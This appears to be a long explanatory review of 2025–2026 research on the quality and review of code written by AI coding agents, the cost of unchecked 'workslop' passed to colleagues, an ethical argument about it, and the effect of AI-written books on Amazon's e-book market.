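In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed individual pull requests instead of whole projects. The study covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 4,027 by people, dating from December 2024 to July 2025, in public projects with more than 100 stars (a kind of bookmark on GitHub). Kraishan checked whether developers reversed the merged pull requests within 90 days. He also searched the added lines for security smells, which are patterns that often signal a weakness, such as a password written into the code.

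| Author of the change | Merged changes followed | Reversed within 90 days | Changes with a security smell | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 4.6% | 52 |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 2.5% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.6% | 96 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | – | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | – | 61 |

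Codex and Devin differ more from each other in how often their changes were reversed than either differs from people. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from people. An average for "AI code" would mislead, because it depends on which agent was most popular. Across all five agents, about 8% of changes were reversed, a lower rate than for people. But Codex made three quarters of the agents' changes, and the rate for the other four together is about 13%.

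The table also cannot be used to rank the products. Developers chose which agent to use and for what, so Codex may have received easier jobs. Codex's changes also came from many projects for which Kraishan had no human pull requests, and some projects reverse changes more readily than others. He identified reversals from the wording of later commits to the file that had changed most. This method misses code that someone rewrote without saying so, and it could count the reversal of a different change to the same file.

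The typical pull request from Claude Code was also nearly ten times as long as a person's, so it had more lines in which a security smell could appear. The differences between each agent and people in security smells per line were negligible. Dividing by size can also make long changes look better than they are. Claude Code's work needed a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people, but at each group's typical length, both rates work out to between two and three follow-up commits per change.

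The evidence on defects agrees with most of the figures on reversals. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by the same five agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less so, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Both studies looked only at code that had passed review, so they don't cover the changes reviewers rejected, which included some of the worst ones.

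### Written instructions for agents

Many teams add files to their repositories telling AI tools how to work there. A file might ban unexplained numbers in the code or require the agent to run a checking program before it finishes. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, looked for such files in the projects from the earlier study of coding agents. They found that 273 projects had them and 236 did not. Their main comparison covers projects where agents were the first visible AI tool.

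| Change after adopting agents | No written instructions | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplication | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions as in those without, even though the projects with instructions added more code. But the estimates are imprecise. Based on the standard errors, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 18% of the time for complexity and about 40% of the time for warnings. These figures treat the two groups as independent, which is only roughly right because they share comparison projects.

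The instructions may also not be the cause. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues checked for them in November 2025, after most projects had been using agents for months. In the main comparison, only about 4% of the projects with instructions had added them before the month of their first pull request by an agent. Teams that write instructions may also review code more carefully or use better models. Projects with instructions tended to be larger and more active, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87 for projects without them. Adding the same amount of complicated code raises complexity by a smaller percentage in a large project than in a small one.

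The researchers call their results hypothesis-generating. A better test would be to add instruction files to a random half of similar projects before they start using an agent. This would take little work, since the files are often only a few pages long and, in a separate sample of company repositories, developers never revised about three quarters of them.

### When agents maintain the code

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment and concludes that the principles that make code easier for people to maintain appear to help agents too. Code that confuses people may therefore still matter even if agents make most future changes. It is still unknown whether the benefits of cleaner code add up over years of changes.

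Coding agents can also make their own later work harder. Zhang (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents the same programming task twice, once starting from code that the project's developers had written and once from code that included the agent's own earlier changes. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The rate fell in all ten combinations of coding system and model that Zhang tested.

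Most of the loss came from earlier tests that the inherited code already failed. An agent that adds Mexico to the delivery function and accidentally changes the Canadian prices leaves a fault for the next task, however neat its code is. Zhang concludes that such failures matter more than code that is harder to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) puts more weight on the code itself. Agents in that study built on earlier changes by agents or people, and the paper reports that agents' code was harder to maintain in ways that the usual automatic measures do not capture.

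So far, people do most of the maintenance. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, examined more than 1,000 files from 100 popular projects. Developers changed files written by agents less often than files written by people. When they did change an agent's file, it was usually to extend a feature, whereas changes to human-written files were more often bug fixes. The agents' code may have had fewer faults, but agents may also have written less important files that few people use.

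### What worsened, and with which tools

| Study | Tools and period | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Cursor, mostly adopted August 2024 to March 2025 | Complexity; total warnings | Duplication; warnings in the stricter analysis | – |
| Borg and colleagues | Code completion, chatbots and AI editors, late 2024 | – | Time to extend the code; CodeHealth; test coverage | – |
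| Agarwal and colleagues | Early coding agents, mostly adopted in mid-2025 | Complexity; warnings where agents came first | Duplication | Comments where AI editors came first |
| Kraishan | Five coding agents, December 2024 to July 2025 | Reversals for Devin | Reversals for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code | Reversals for Codex |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | The same five agents, up to November 2025 | – | Defects, for the most part | – |
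| Zhang | Coding agents in a 2026 experiment | Success on later tasks | – | – |

The strongest evidence that code quality declines is an increase in complexity, though that finding depends on the statistical method. Warnings rose mainly because there was more code. Both are signs of possible problems later. Researchers who measured those problems directly, as reversals, defects or time lost by the next developer, mostly found no difference between AI-assisted and human code. But they followed the code for 90 days or a single task, and technical debt may take years to show. The most recent of these project records also end in November 2025, and agents have changed a great deal since then. Newer agents may write simpler code, or they may write so much more of it that total complexity rises faster.

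## Review and the people who receive the work

Reviewing a code change takes a colleague's time, which costs the company as much as the author's. The same goes for reading the analyst's weekly report. If she sends it almost unchecked, her managers may spend longer working out what it means and whether to believe it. The company saves time only if she saves more than the extra time they spend.

### Time saved and time passed on

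Suppose the analyst needs 30 minutes to check and tighten the AI's draft. If she skips this step, each manager needs an extra 10 minutes to find the main point and ask about an odd figure. Skipping it saves the company 20 minutes if one manager reads the draft, but wastes 30 minutes if six do, because they lose an hour between them. The break-even point is three readers, and with more than three, the company saves time if the analyst checks the draft.

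The result also depends on who reads the work. An expert might spot in 2 minutes a mistake that would take the analyst half an hour to find, so it may make sense for her to send him a rough draft. But a senior manager's time costs the company more than hers. If the readers miss a mistake, the damage may far outweigh the time saved.

The analyst has little reason to do this sum, because she gains the 30 minutes and her colleagues lose the hour. Each manager loses only 10 minutes, which is hardly worth a complaint, so she may never hear about it. She also isn't billed for their time, whereas a company that hires a freelancer to repair AI work sees the cost on an invoice. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that demand for such repair work is rising.

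Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, complained in September 2026 about employees who pass on AI output without checking that it is useful or correct. He called such output "slop grenades" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). His example was a needlessly long AI-written email that the recipient has to summarize with another AI system. Two lines written by the sender would have been quicker to read and would have avoided the risk of a summary leaving out something important.

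Many recipients share his view. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work they receive. About 990 people answered. Sixty-four percent wrote that senders should read and verify the work first, and 19% objected to senders leaving this to the recipient. One asked, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" Another told colleagues to assume that he or she had already asked an AI system. People wrote whatever came to mind, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs.

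Telling the recipient about the AI does not necessarily help. About 12% of respondents wanted senders to disclose AI use, but 14 people objected to labels such as "please verify", because the sender is then openly leaving the checking to the recipient. A more specific note could save time. If the analyst writes that she checked the totals but not the comments on each region, a manager knows where to look. Five percent wanted this kind of detail. Another 5% saw no need for special disclosure, or thought that the real lapse was not using AI.

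### A company that doubled its pull requests

Some companies set numerical targets for what their staff should produce with AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), from the research group that examined Cursor, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so the researchers regard the results as an upper bound for the industry.

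The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of this increase came from AI, comparing developers whose AI use changed with coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase at the April 2026 level of use.

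The remaining factor of about 1.4 came from a rise that users and non-users shared. It may reflect pressure from the target, or AI that affected everyone, such as automatic reviewers and tools missing from the company's usage logs. AI's full effect could therefore be between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose how much to use AI, and productive developers may use it more because they have more to do. When the researchers estimated a single average effect of using AI, without letting it grow with use, their results ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method.

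#### Whether developers gamed the target

He and colleagues found no sign that developers were raising their pull request counts by splitting changes into smaller ones. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers did not pad the count with routine updates either. At the April 2026 level of AI use, the researchers estimate that each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, but 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes.

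The timing also counts against gaming. Output rose by only about 10% when the company announced the target, and most of the later gain followed each developer's own use of AI. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the increase, since developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1.

These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not show how valuable the added code was. AI may write more lines for the same job. The researchers also used titles to sort pull requests into features, fixes and routine work, and AI writes more uniform titles than people do.

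#### Twice as much to review

The company also had more active developers by 2026, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each roughly doubled. Automatic AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% later. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

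Because falling shares of a growing total are easy to misread, the table converts them into numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The conversion is approximate because it assumes that the earlier shares apply to those months.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
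| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, an increase slightly larger than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed work as before and approved the rest with less discussion. A silent approval does not prove neglect, since the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold.

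Detailed review also became slower. The slowest tenth of merged changes with a written human comment initially took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more changes skipped written human review. Whether skipping it lowered quality depends partly on how well the automatic reviewers worked, which the study did not test.

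#### Reversals and repairs

He and colleagues counted the pull requests that undid an earlier change. These reversals fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the share did not rise among developers who started using AI. But at the April 2026 level of AI use, the number of reversals per developer was 1.4 times as high as without AI, while the total number of pull requests per developer was 1.8 times as high.

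Suppose a developer used to open 100 pull requests, of which 5 undid earlier changes. She now opens 180, of which 7 do. The share of reversals has fallen from 5% to 3.9%, so the average change may be no worse, but her colleagues and customers have to deal with 7 reversals instead of 5. A company that cares about the number of disruptions has reason to worry about that increase.

Both figures leave out faults that nobody has noticed, and people were reading less of the code. They also leave out faults that developers patch, and AI may make patching quicker. The researchers estimate that bug fixes grew from about 14% of a developer's pull requests to about 20%. They did not have the company's records of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

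The researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. Developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test counts only fixes by the original author, so it misses the work of colleagues who found and repaired faults themselves.

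He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They warn that their measures do not cover defects, service failures or how easily others can maintain the code. They had earlier found that complexity rose in projects with Cursor, which suggests one kind of damage that might take more than ten months to show up in reversals.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Not every organisation had the same experience as the company. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined merged pull requests in public projects from 224 organisations, including leading AI developers. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if a human other than its author had formally reviewed it.

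| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | About 80% | About 80% |
| AI detected | – | Typically about 8 points lower |
| From accounts with very high volume | About 50% | Fell below 30% |

The 8-point gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, regardless of how many changes they make. This suggests that most of the gap comes from prolific contributors whose work gets less review, and that the typical person's AI-assisted changes get about as much review as other changes. The very low rates come from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, usually with automation. Bodkin and colleagues classified these accounts by volume, whether or not they used AI. In projects that were active throughout, these accounts' review rate fell less, to about 40%.

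Human reviewers did write fewer comments per changed line. By June 2026, their rate was 36% of the early 2024 rate for all changes on AI-assisted changes, and 46% on other changes. Bodkin and colleagues regard this as a sign of reduced attention. It could also mean that reviewers wrote as many comments as before on much longer changes, since the median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code.

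The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is rough, because developers often leave no trace of using AI. Bodkin and colleagues detected it in 17% of changes by the end, which they call a minimum. Some changes in the other group must therefore have involved AI too, which may help explain why comments became sparser in both groups. The paper also argues that independent auditors should ask developers to explain their AI-written work, and that a project should stop if they cannot.

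### The workslop survey

Outside programming, few workplaces record how much time people spend on one another's documents, so researchers have surveyed the people who receive them. The best-known survey appeared in Harvard Business Review as *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025). The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab questioned 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025.

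Forty percent of those surveyed said they had received workslop in the past month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues of the same rank. Eighteen percent of respondents had received it from people they managed, and 16% from managers or others above them. Dealing with each piece took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes.

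At first, only 18% of AI users said they had sent AI-generated content that was unhelpful or of low effort or quality, Axios reported. But BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 53% of employees admit to sending workslop at least some of the time. The answers seem to depend heavily on how often someone has to send poor work to be counted. In Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’*, only one in ten said that at least half of the AI material they sent was poor.

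#### The $9 million estimate

The researchers used respondents' salaries to value the lost time at $186 a month for each affected worker. In a company of 10,000 people, 40% would be affected, so the yearly cost is

10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million,

which the researchers give as $9 million or slightly more. The Decoder describes the $186 as a cost for every employee, but that would come to $22 million.

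The estimates of time and frequency are hard to reconcile. At $50 an hour, for example, $186 pays for 3.7 hours, or about two pieces of workslop a month. If two pieces are 15.4% of the work someone receives, that person receives only about 13 pieces of work a month. That could be right if respondents counted only major documents. If they also counted emails and short memos, they must have ignored most of the workslop or dealt with it far more quickly than they said.

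The estimate also covers only losses. BetterUp calls it a floor because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff who quit. But it also leaves out the time senders saved, so it does not show whether AI made the company better or worse off.

#### What the respondents could know

Respondents had to judge whether a document was poor, how much time they had lost to it and whether AI had written it, which many could only guess. Some of the Microsoft employees treated stock phrases or long dashes as signs that nobody had reviewed a text, which could lead them to suspect a colleague who writes that way. Other AI text goes unnoticed. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who edit AI output to look like human work, sometimes by adding mistakes. The 40% figure may therefore be too high or too low.

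The survey also has no baseline from before AI. Suppose 35% of workers received a poor document from a colleague in a typical month in 2021. If the same colleagues now use AI to write equally poor documents, most of the 40% would have received one without AI. To estimate what AI added, researchers would have had to ask the same question, without mentioning AI, before and after people started using it.

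BetterUp has a commercial interest in the results. In its summary, it blames poor leadership and "depleted" employees and presents its own coaching platform as the solution. It also says that trust within a team reduces workslop by 61%. A survey taken at one time cannot show that trust causes the reduction, because people may trust a team more when its members send them good work. Stanford's involvement offers some reassurance about the methods, but the results still rely on guesswork and lack a baseline.

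#### Later surveys

*Workslop*, a 2026 preprint by Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, reports similar results from a representative survey of 962 American desk workers. Thirty-eight percent had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, and 52.7% had sent at least some. The preprint is by largely the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication.

Its figures still indicate the scale of the problem. If 38% of employees each lose 3.4 hours a month, the average over all employees is 1.3 hours, less than 1% of working time. A company would still save time overall if AI saved an average of 20 minutes a week per employee. This calculation leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may do more harm than the hours spent on the others.

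The radio station Q92.3 reports on an independent survey of 2,078 employed Americans that Founder Reports ran in April 2026. Forty-five percent said they had fixed or redone a co-worker's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI, but only 7% said they did so regularly. This supports the claim that many people have met the problem, though it again depends on respondents guessing who used AI.

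Other figures vary too much to accept without question. HR Dive reports that more than half of the 1,000 American workers in a survey by Zety, which sells résumé templates, had received workslop from a manager. In the BetterUp survey, the figure was 16%. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* reports that users of AI in large companies spent 4.5 hours a week revising AI output, based on a survey by Zapier, a software company. Only 1% of those users said AI made them less productive. The revision time falls mostly on the users themselves, and it does not show how much work they passed on to colleagues.

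The software company Workday tried to compare losses with gains. According to HR Dive, it found that rework and poor output cancelled nearly 40% of the productivity gained from AI, which would leave more than 60% of the gain. However, Workday sells AI software, and its estimate also depends on what people would have done without AI, which is hard to work out.

### When withholding effort is wrong

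Even if a company saves time overall, the colleague who has to repair a bad report may feel that the sender has wronged her. De Fine Licht agrees that this can be so, but he does not base it on how hard the sender worked. Since hollow text does not prove laziness, anger at the sender is often a poor guide. On his account, withholding effort matters morally because of the burdens it places on other people. His argument has four premises:

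1. There is a moral reason not to make others worse off, and it is stronger when the harm is more severe.
2. It is also stronger when the person could easily have avoided the harm.
3. It is stronger when the harm would not have happened anyway.
4. A reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than a reason to provide a benefit of the same size.

He concludes that sending workslop is wrong when it imposes substantial burdens that would not otherwise have arisen and that the sender could reasonably have prevented. For instance, the analyst acts wrongly if she sends invented sales figures that take her colleagues a day to correct when she could have checked them in five minutes. She may do nothing wrong if her report is a little vague, if she had no time to improve it, or if her team has agreed to exchange rough drafts.

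De Fine Licht illustrates the fourth premise with a worker who saves 30 minutes by sending unreviewed AI output, while a colleague loses an hour as a result. This example does not really test the premise, because the total time rises and anyone adding up the hours would also object. The earlier case of a single reader is a better test, because the analyst saves 30 minutes and her manager loses 10, a net gain of 20 minutes for the company.

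An act consequentialist, who judges each act by its total effects, would say the analyst should send the report. The consequentialist would give the manager's 10 minutes the same weight as any 10 of the analyst's, and see no reason to protect him if doing so burdened someone else more. If colleagues regularly save 30 minutes by taking 10 from one another, everyone ends up with more time. De Fine Licht concedes in a footnote that classical act consequentialism rejects his fourth premise. He replies that its followers could still adopt the premise as a practical rule, and that his argument requires only that all four considerations bear on the decision.

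The consequentialist's reply is convincing for small burdens that colleagues take turns bearing. They could reasonably agree to such an exchange, and de Fine Licht accepts that consent can make it permissible. The reply is less convincing when the same people always do the repairs. De Fine Licht cites figures from Liebscher and colleagues in which recipients of workslop traced it to an average of 2.2 colleagues, or roughly one in five of those they worked with regularly. This suggests some people may send much more workslop than they receive. The net effect might still be positive, but the recipients would have a fair complaint about how the repair work is divided.

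Agreement among colleagues does not cover outsiders. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, cite an A$440,000 report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the federal government. The firm apologised after the report turned out to contain several AI-generated errors. A client in this position has not agreed to check the work and may not know that it needs checking. De Fine Licht therefore sets a stricter standard where clients, patients or the public could suffer serious harm. He allows that sending rough AI work may even be a duty in rare cases, for example if it is the only way to prevent a worker's severe burnout, but not if it puts outsiders at grave risk.

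De Fine Licht also separates whether an act is wrong from whether the person is to blame for it. A worker may send something harmful because she could not recognise the mistake or because her deadline left no time to look for it. AI may also make it easier for people to overlook their own part in the harm. De Fine Licht cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were much more willing to let a machine cheat for them if they could give it a vague goal instead of an explicit instruction. He notes that these experiments concerned deliberate dishonesty, so they apply only partly to careless work.

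He thinks managers often bear more responsibility than the sender because they set the deadlines, the targets and the time allowed for review. The software company's target counted merged pull requests but did not count the reviewers' workload. He and his colleagues recommend that companies with such targets also set goals for how much of the work humans review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

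## More producers and a lower average

A company decides who writes its reports, but almost anyone can publish a novel or an app. When AI makes these easier to produce, people publish works they would not otherwise have made. Average quality can then fall even if established producers do as well as before, just as adding reports by five inexperienced colleagues can lower a company's average without affecting the ten analysts' work. Readers may still gain if some of the extra works are good.

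### How newcomers change the choice

People publish a book when they expect it to be worth the effort. If a travel guide takes 400 hours to write, only someone who hopes for many readers or enjoys the work will write one. If AI cuts the time to ten hours, even a guide that sells thirty copies may be worth publishing.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, describe the effect on readers with three numbers: how many works appear, their average quality and how widely their quality varies. Suppose authors publish 1,000 books a month, with an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of the books score between 40 and 60. AI then brings in 2,000 more, with an average of 40 and the same spread. The new average is

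(1,000 × 50 + 2,000 × 40) / 3,000 ≈ 43.3.

The original 1,000 books are as good as before. If quality follows a bell curve, about 67 of them and about 12 of the new books score above 65. Readers who want a book that good now have about 79 to choose from, although such books have fallen from 6.7% to 2.6% of the total.

If the newcomers' standard deviation is 5 instead of 10, the average still falls to 43.3, but almost none of the new books exceed 65. AI might have this effect if it helped everyone write similar books that were competent but forgettable.

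| | Original 1,000 books | With 2,000 varied newcomers (spread 10) | With 2,000 similar newcomers (spread 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 50 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Books above 65 | 67 | 79 | 67 |
| 10th-best book | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| 100th-best book | 62.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| 500th-best book | 50.0 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| Score needed to be in the top tenth | 62.8 | 57.7 | 55.3 |

The score needed to reach the top tenth falls because the top tenth now contains 300 books instead of 100. But the 100th-best book cannot get worse as long as the original authors keep publishing. If the newcomers are varied, it gets slightly better, and the 500th-best improves more. The very best books hardly change. A reader who picks a book at random is worse off, but one who can find the best books on an unusual subject may be better off.

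### E-books on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's listings to estimate how many English-language e-books appeared each month from 2020 to 2025. The monthly number rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Travel grew fastest, and its peak month in 2025 had about nine times as many new books as its peak month in 2022.

To measure how much people used the books, the researchers counted reader ratings for a random sample of about 330,000. They estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after publication, because older books have had longer to collect them. They also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through the AI detector Pangram, which found almost no AI text in books published before 2023. The share of new books with detected AI text reached 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

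*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how readers voice suspicions about authorship, warns that the accuracy of AI detectors varies sharply with how someone produced the text. The number of books released each month provides a rough check on detection. If people kept publishing 100,000 books a month without AI and the total reached 300,000, two thirds of the books would involve AI. Reimers and Waldfogel made this calculation for each month, and the result stayed close to the share that Pangram detected.

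Books with detected AI received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Their average score was also about 0.2 stars lower, and they ranked lower in sales. Books released after 2022 were used less on average, but use of those without detected AI stayed roughly constant. The average fell mainly because AI books made up a growing share of releases, which is the same composition effect as in the invented example.

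The current version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that authors who were already active have published more since AI writing tools spread, while their output without AI has been stable. There is therefore little sign that newcomers drove out the books these authors wrote without AI.

### Who writes the AI books

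A book written with AI may attract fewer readers because AI made it worse or because its author would have attracted few readers anyway. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel followed more than 6,000 authors in eight narrow book categories, such as economics and women detectives. Over 40% of the 2023–2025 releases by authors who first published after 2022 contained detected AI, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before. Among these earlier authors, those whose old books had sold well were less likely to use AI.

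In 2023, AI books in these categories received about 89% fewer ratings than other books. When the researchers compared books by the same author, the gap was only about 35%. The same-author gap was about 40% of the overall gap that year and just over a third of it across the whole period. Most of the difference in the number of ratings therefore came from which authors chose AI.

The remaining third may overstate the harm AI does to a book. An author might write her main series herself and use AI for a quick side project that she barely advertises. The side project would probably have had fewer readers even if she had written it without AI. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to randomly choose which of an author's planned books she could use it for.

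The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, including when comparing books by the same author. Authors who had already published several AI books did not do clearly better with the next one, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement to better AI rather than practice. By 2025, some AI books were among the more widely read releases.

### How the estimates changed

The effect on readers looks much smaller in later versions of the paper than in the first, from January 2026. Reimers and Waldfogel measure it as consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. In their model, a new book adds to this surplus if some readers prefer it to everything else they could read or do, but it adds less if it closely resembles books they already have.

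| Version | Which books improved at a given rank | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The top 1,000 in each category and month, except the top 100 | 21% from the actual releases; "a quarter to a half" in the long run |
| NBER summary, May 2026 | Books outside the top 100 | About 5% from the actual releases; about 10% at the peak release rate |
| May 2026 revision | Books outside the top 200 | 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025 |
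| Current version | More "modestly used" books | Raised "only modestly" |

In January, before testing individual books for AI, Reimers and Waldfogel compared two hypothetical worlds, one where all books were produced as they were in 2020–2022 and one where all were produced as they were in 2023–2025. With the same number of books in both, the second world would have been 13% worse for readers. With the larger number of releases, it would have been 21% better, or 53% better if releases stayed at three times their old level. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the working paper's publisher, NBER, also gives the 13% loss but puts the two gains at about 5% and 10%.

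For each year, the May revision compares the value of all new books with the value of only those without detected AI. Books with detected AI made up more than half of the 2025 releases but raised consumer surplus by 7%, partly because they were cheaper. The estimate ranges from about 3% if readers see books as close substitutes to 10% if they see them as more distinct.

This comparison assumes that without AI, nobody would have written the AI books. Some of the authors would have written books anyway, perhaps better ones, so the true gain may be smaller. The model also leaves out the time readers spend looking through three times as many titles.

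Both versions report that the most popular books did not improve. The change from the top 100 to the top 200 may mean little, because the January analysis used groups of 100 books and the May revision used groups of 200. In the invented example, too, newcomers barely affect the quality of the tenth-best book but clearly raise that of the 500th-best.

The new title replaces "quality" with "usage", which describes the evidence better. In the May revision, the authors defined quality as whatever leads people to buy a book. By that definition, a walking guide with a dangerous mistake in its route could count as high quality if it sold well. Star ratings come closer to what readers thought, but an excellent guide by an unknown author might have no ratings at all. EconPapers' *Details about Imke Reimers*, last updated in August 2026, lists the paper under the new title.

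### When established producers lose

An author can write as well as before and still earn less. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied daily sales of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged more than 25% of the text as AI in one fifth of the novels, and these earned 11% of the revenue up to 90 days after release. Novels with no detected AI made up 63% of the sample and earned 73% of the revenue.

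Revenue per book nevertheless fell among books with no AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels released in 2023 with those released in 2025, over the same period around their launch, and found a decline in seven of eight genres. The comparison excludes AI books, so their low earnings cannot have pulled down the average, but they may have taken readers from the other books. Books with no AI held 88% of the top 25 sales positions in the genres and months where AI books were rarest, but as little as about 63% where AI books made up more of the catalogue.

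Revenue per book for novels without AI rose in only one genre, a category combining fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it increased by 35%. AI reached this genre last and spread least there, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as a sign that AI caused the decline in other genres. This evidence is suggestive, but fantasy may simply have become more popular. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, before falling in 2025.

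The paper's most striking figures are weaker evidence, because the sample contains only novels published since January 2023. The number of novels selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while revenue grew only ninefold. But the sample started with almost no novels, so even if authors had published at a constant rate, the number on sale would have grown about 13-fold by early 2026, the thirteenth quarter. Revenue per novel would probably have fallen too, since older novels usually sell less than new ones.

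These losses can be consistent with stable use of non-AI books across Amazon, since Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings in every category, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at fiction and counted dollars in the first months. Lower earnings could still affect quality later if good authors stop writing.

Some illustrators are already uploading less. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, examined Pixiv, a site where artists share illustrations, many of them of characters from games and comics. Artists reduced their uploads more when the characters they drew attracted more AI images. If some of the pictures people would have made without AI are missing, the 100th-best picture could get worse.

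Newcomers can also be better than the producers they replace. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for images and found that AI crowded out images made without it, but that the entry of firms using AI increased the quality and variety of the images offered and bought. An average falls only if the newcomers' work is worse than what was there before or displaces better work.

### More code, fewer extra releases

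In software, a large increase in production can shrink before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. It compared each adopter of the first two with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and for the third it counted the work the agents submitted.

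The table shows the estimated increase about five to seven months after adoption. A release is a numbered version of a program that its developers publish for others to use.

| | Code completion | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,600% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +150% |
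| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

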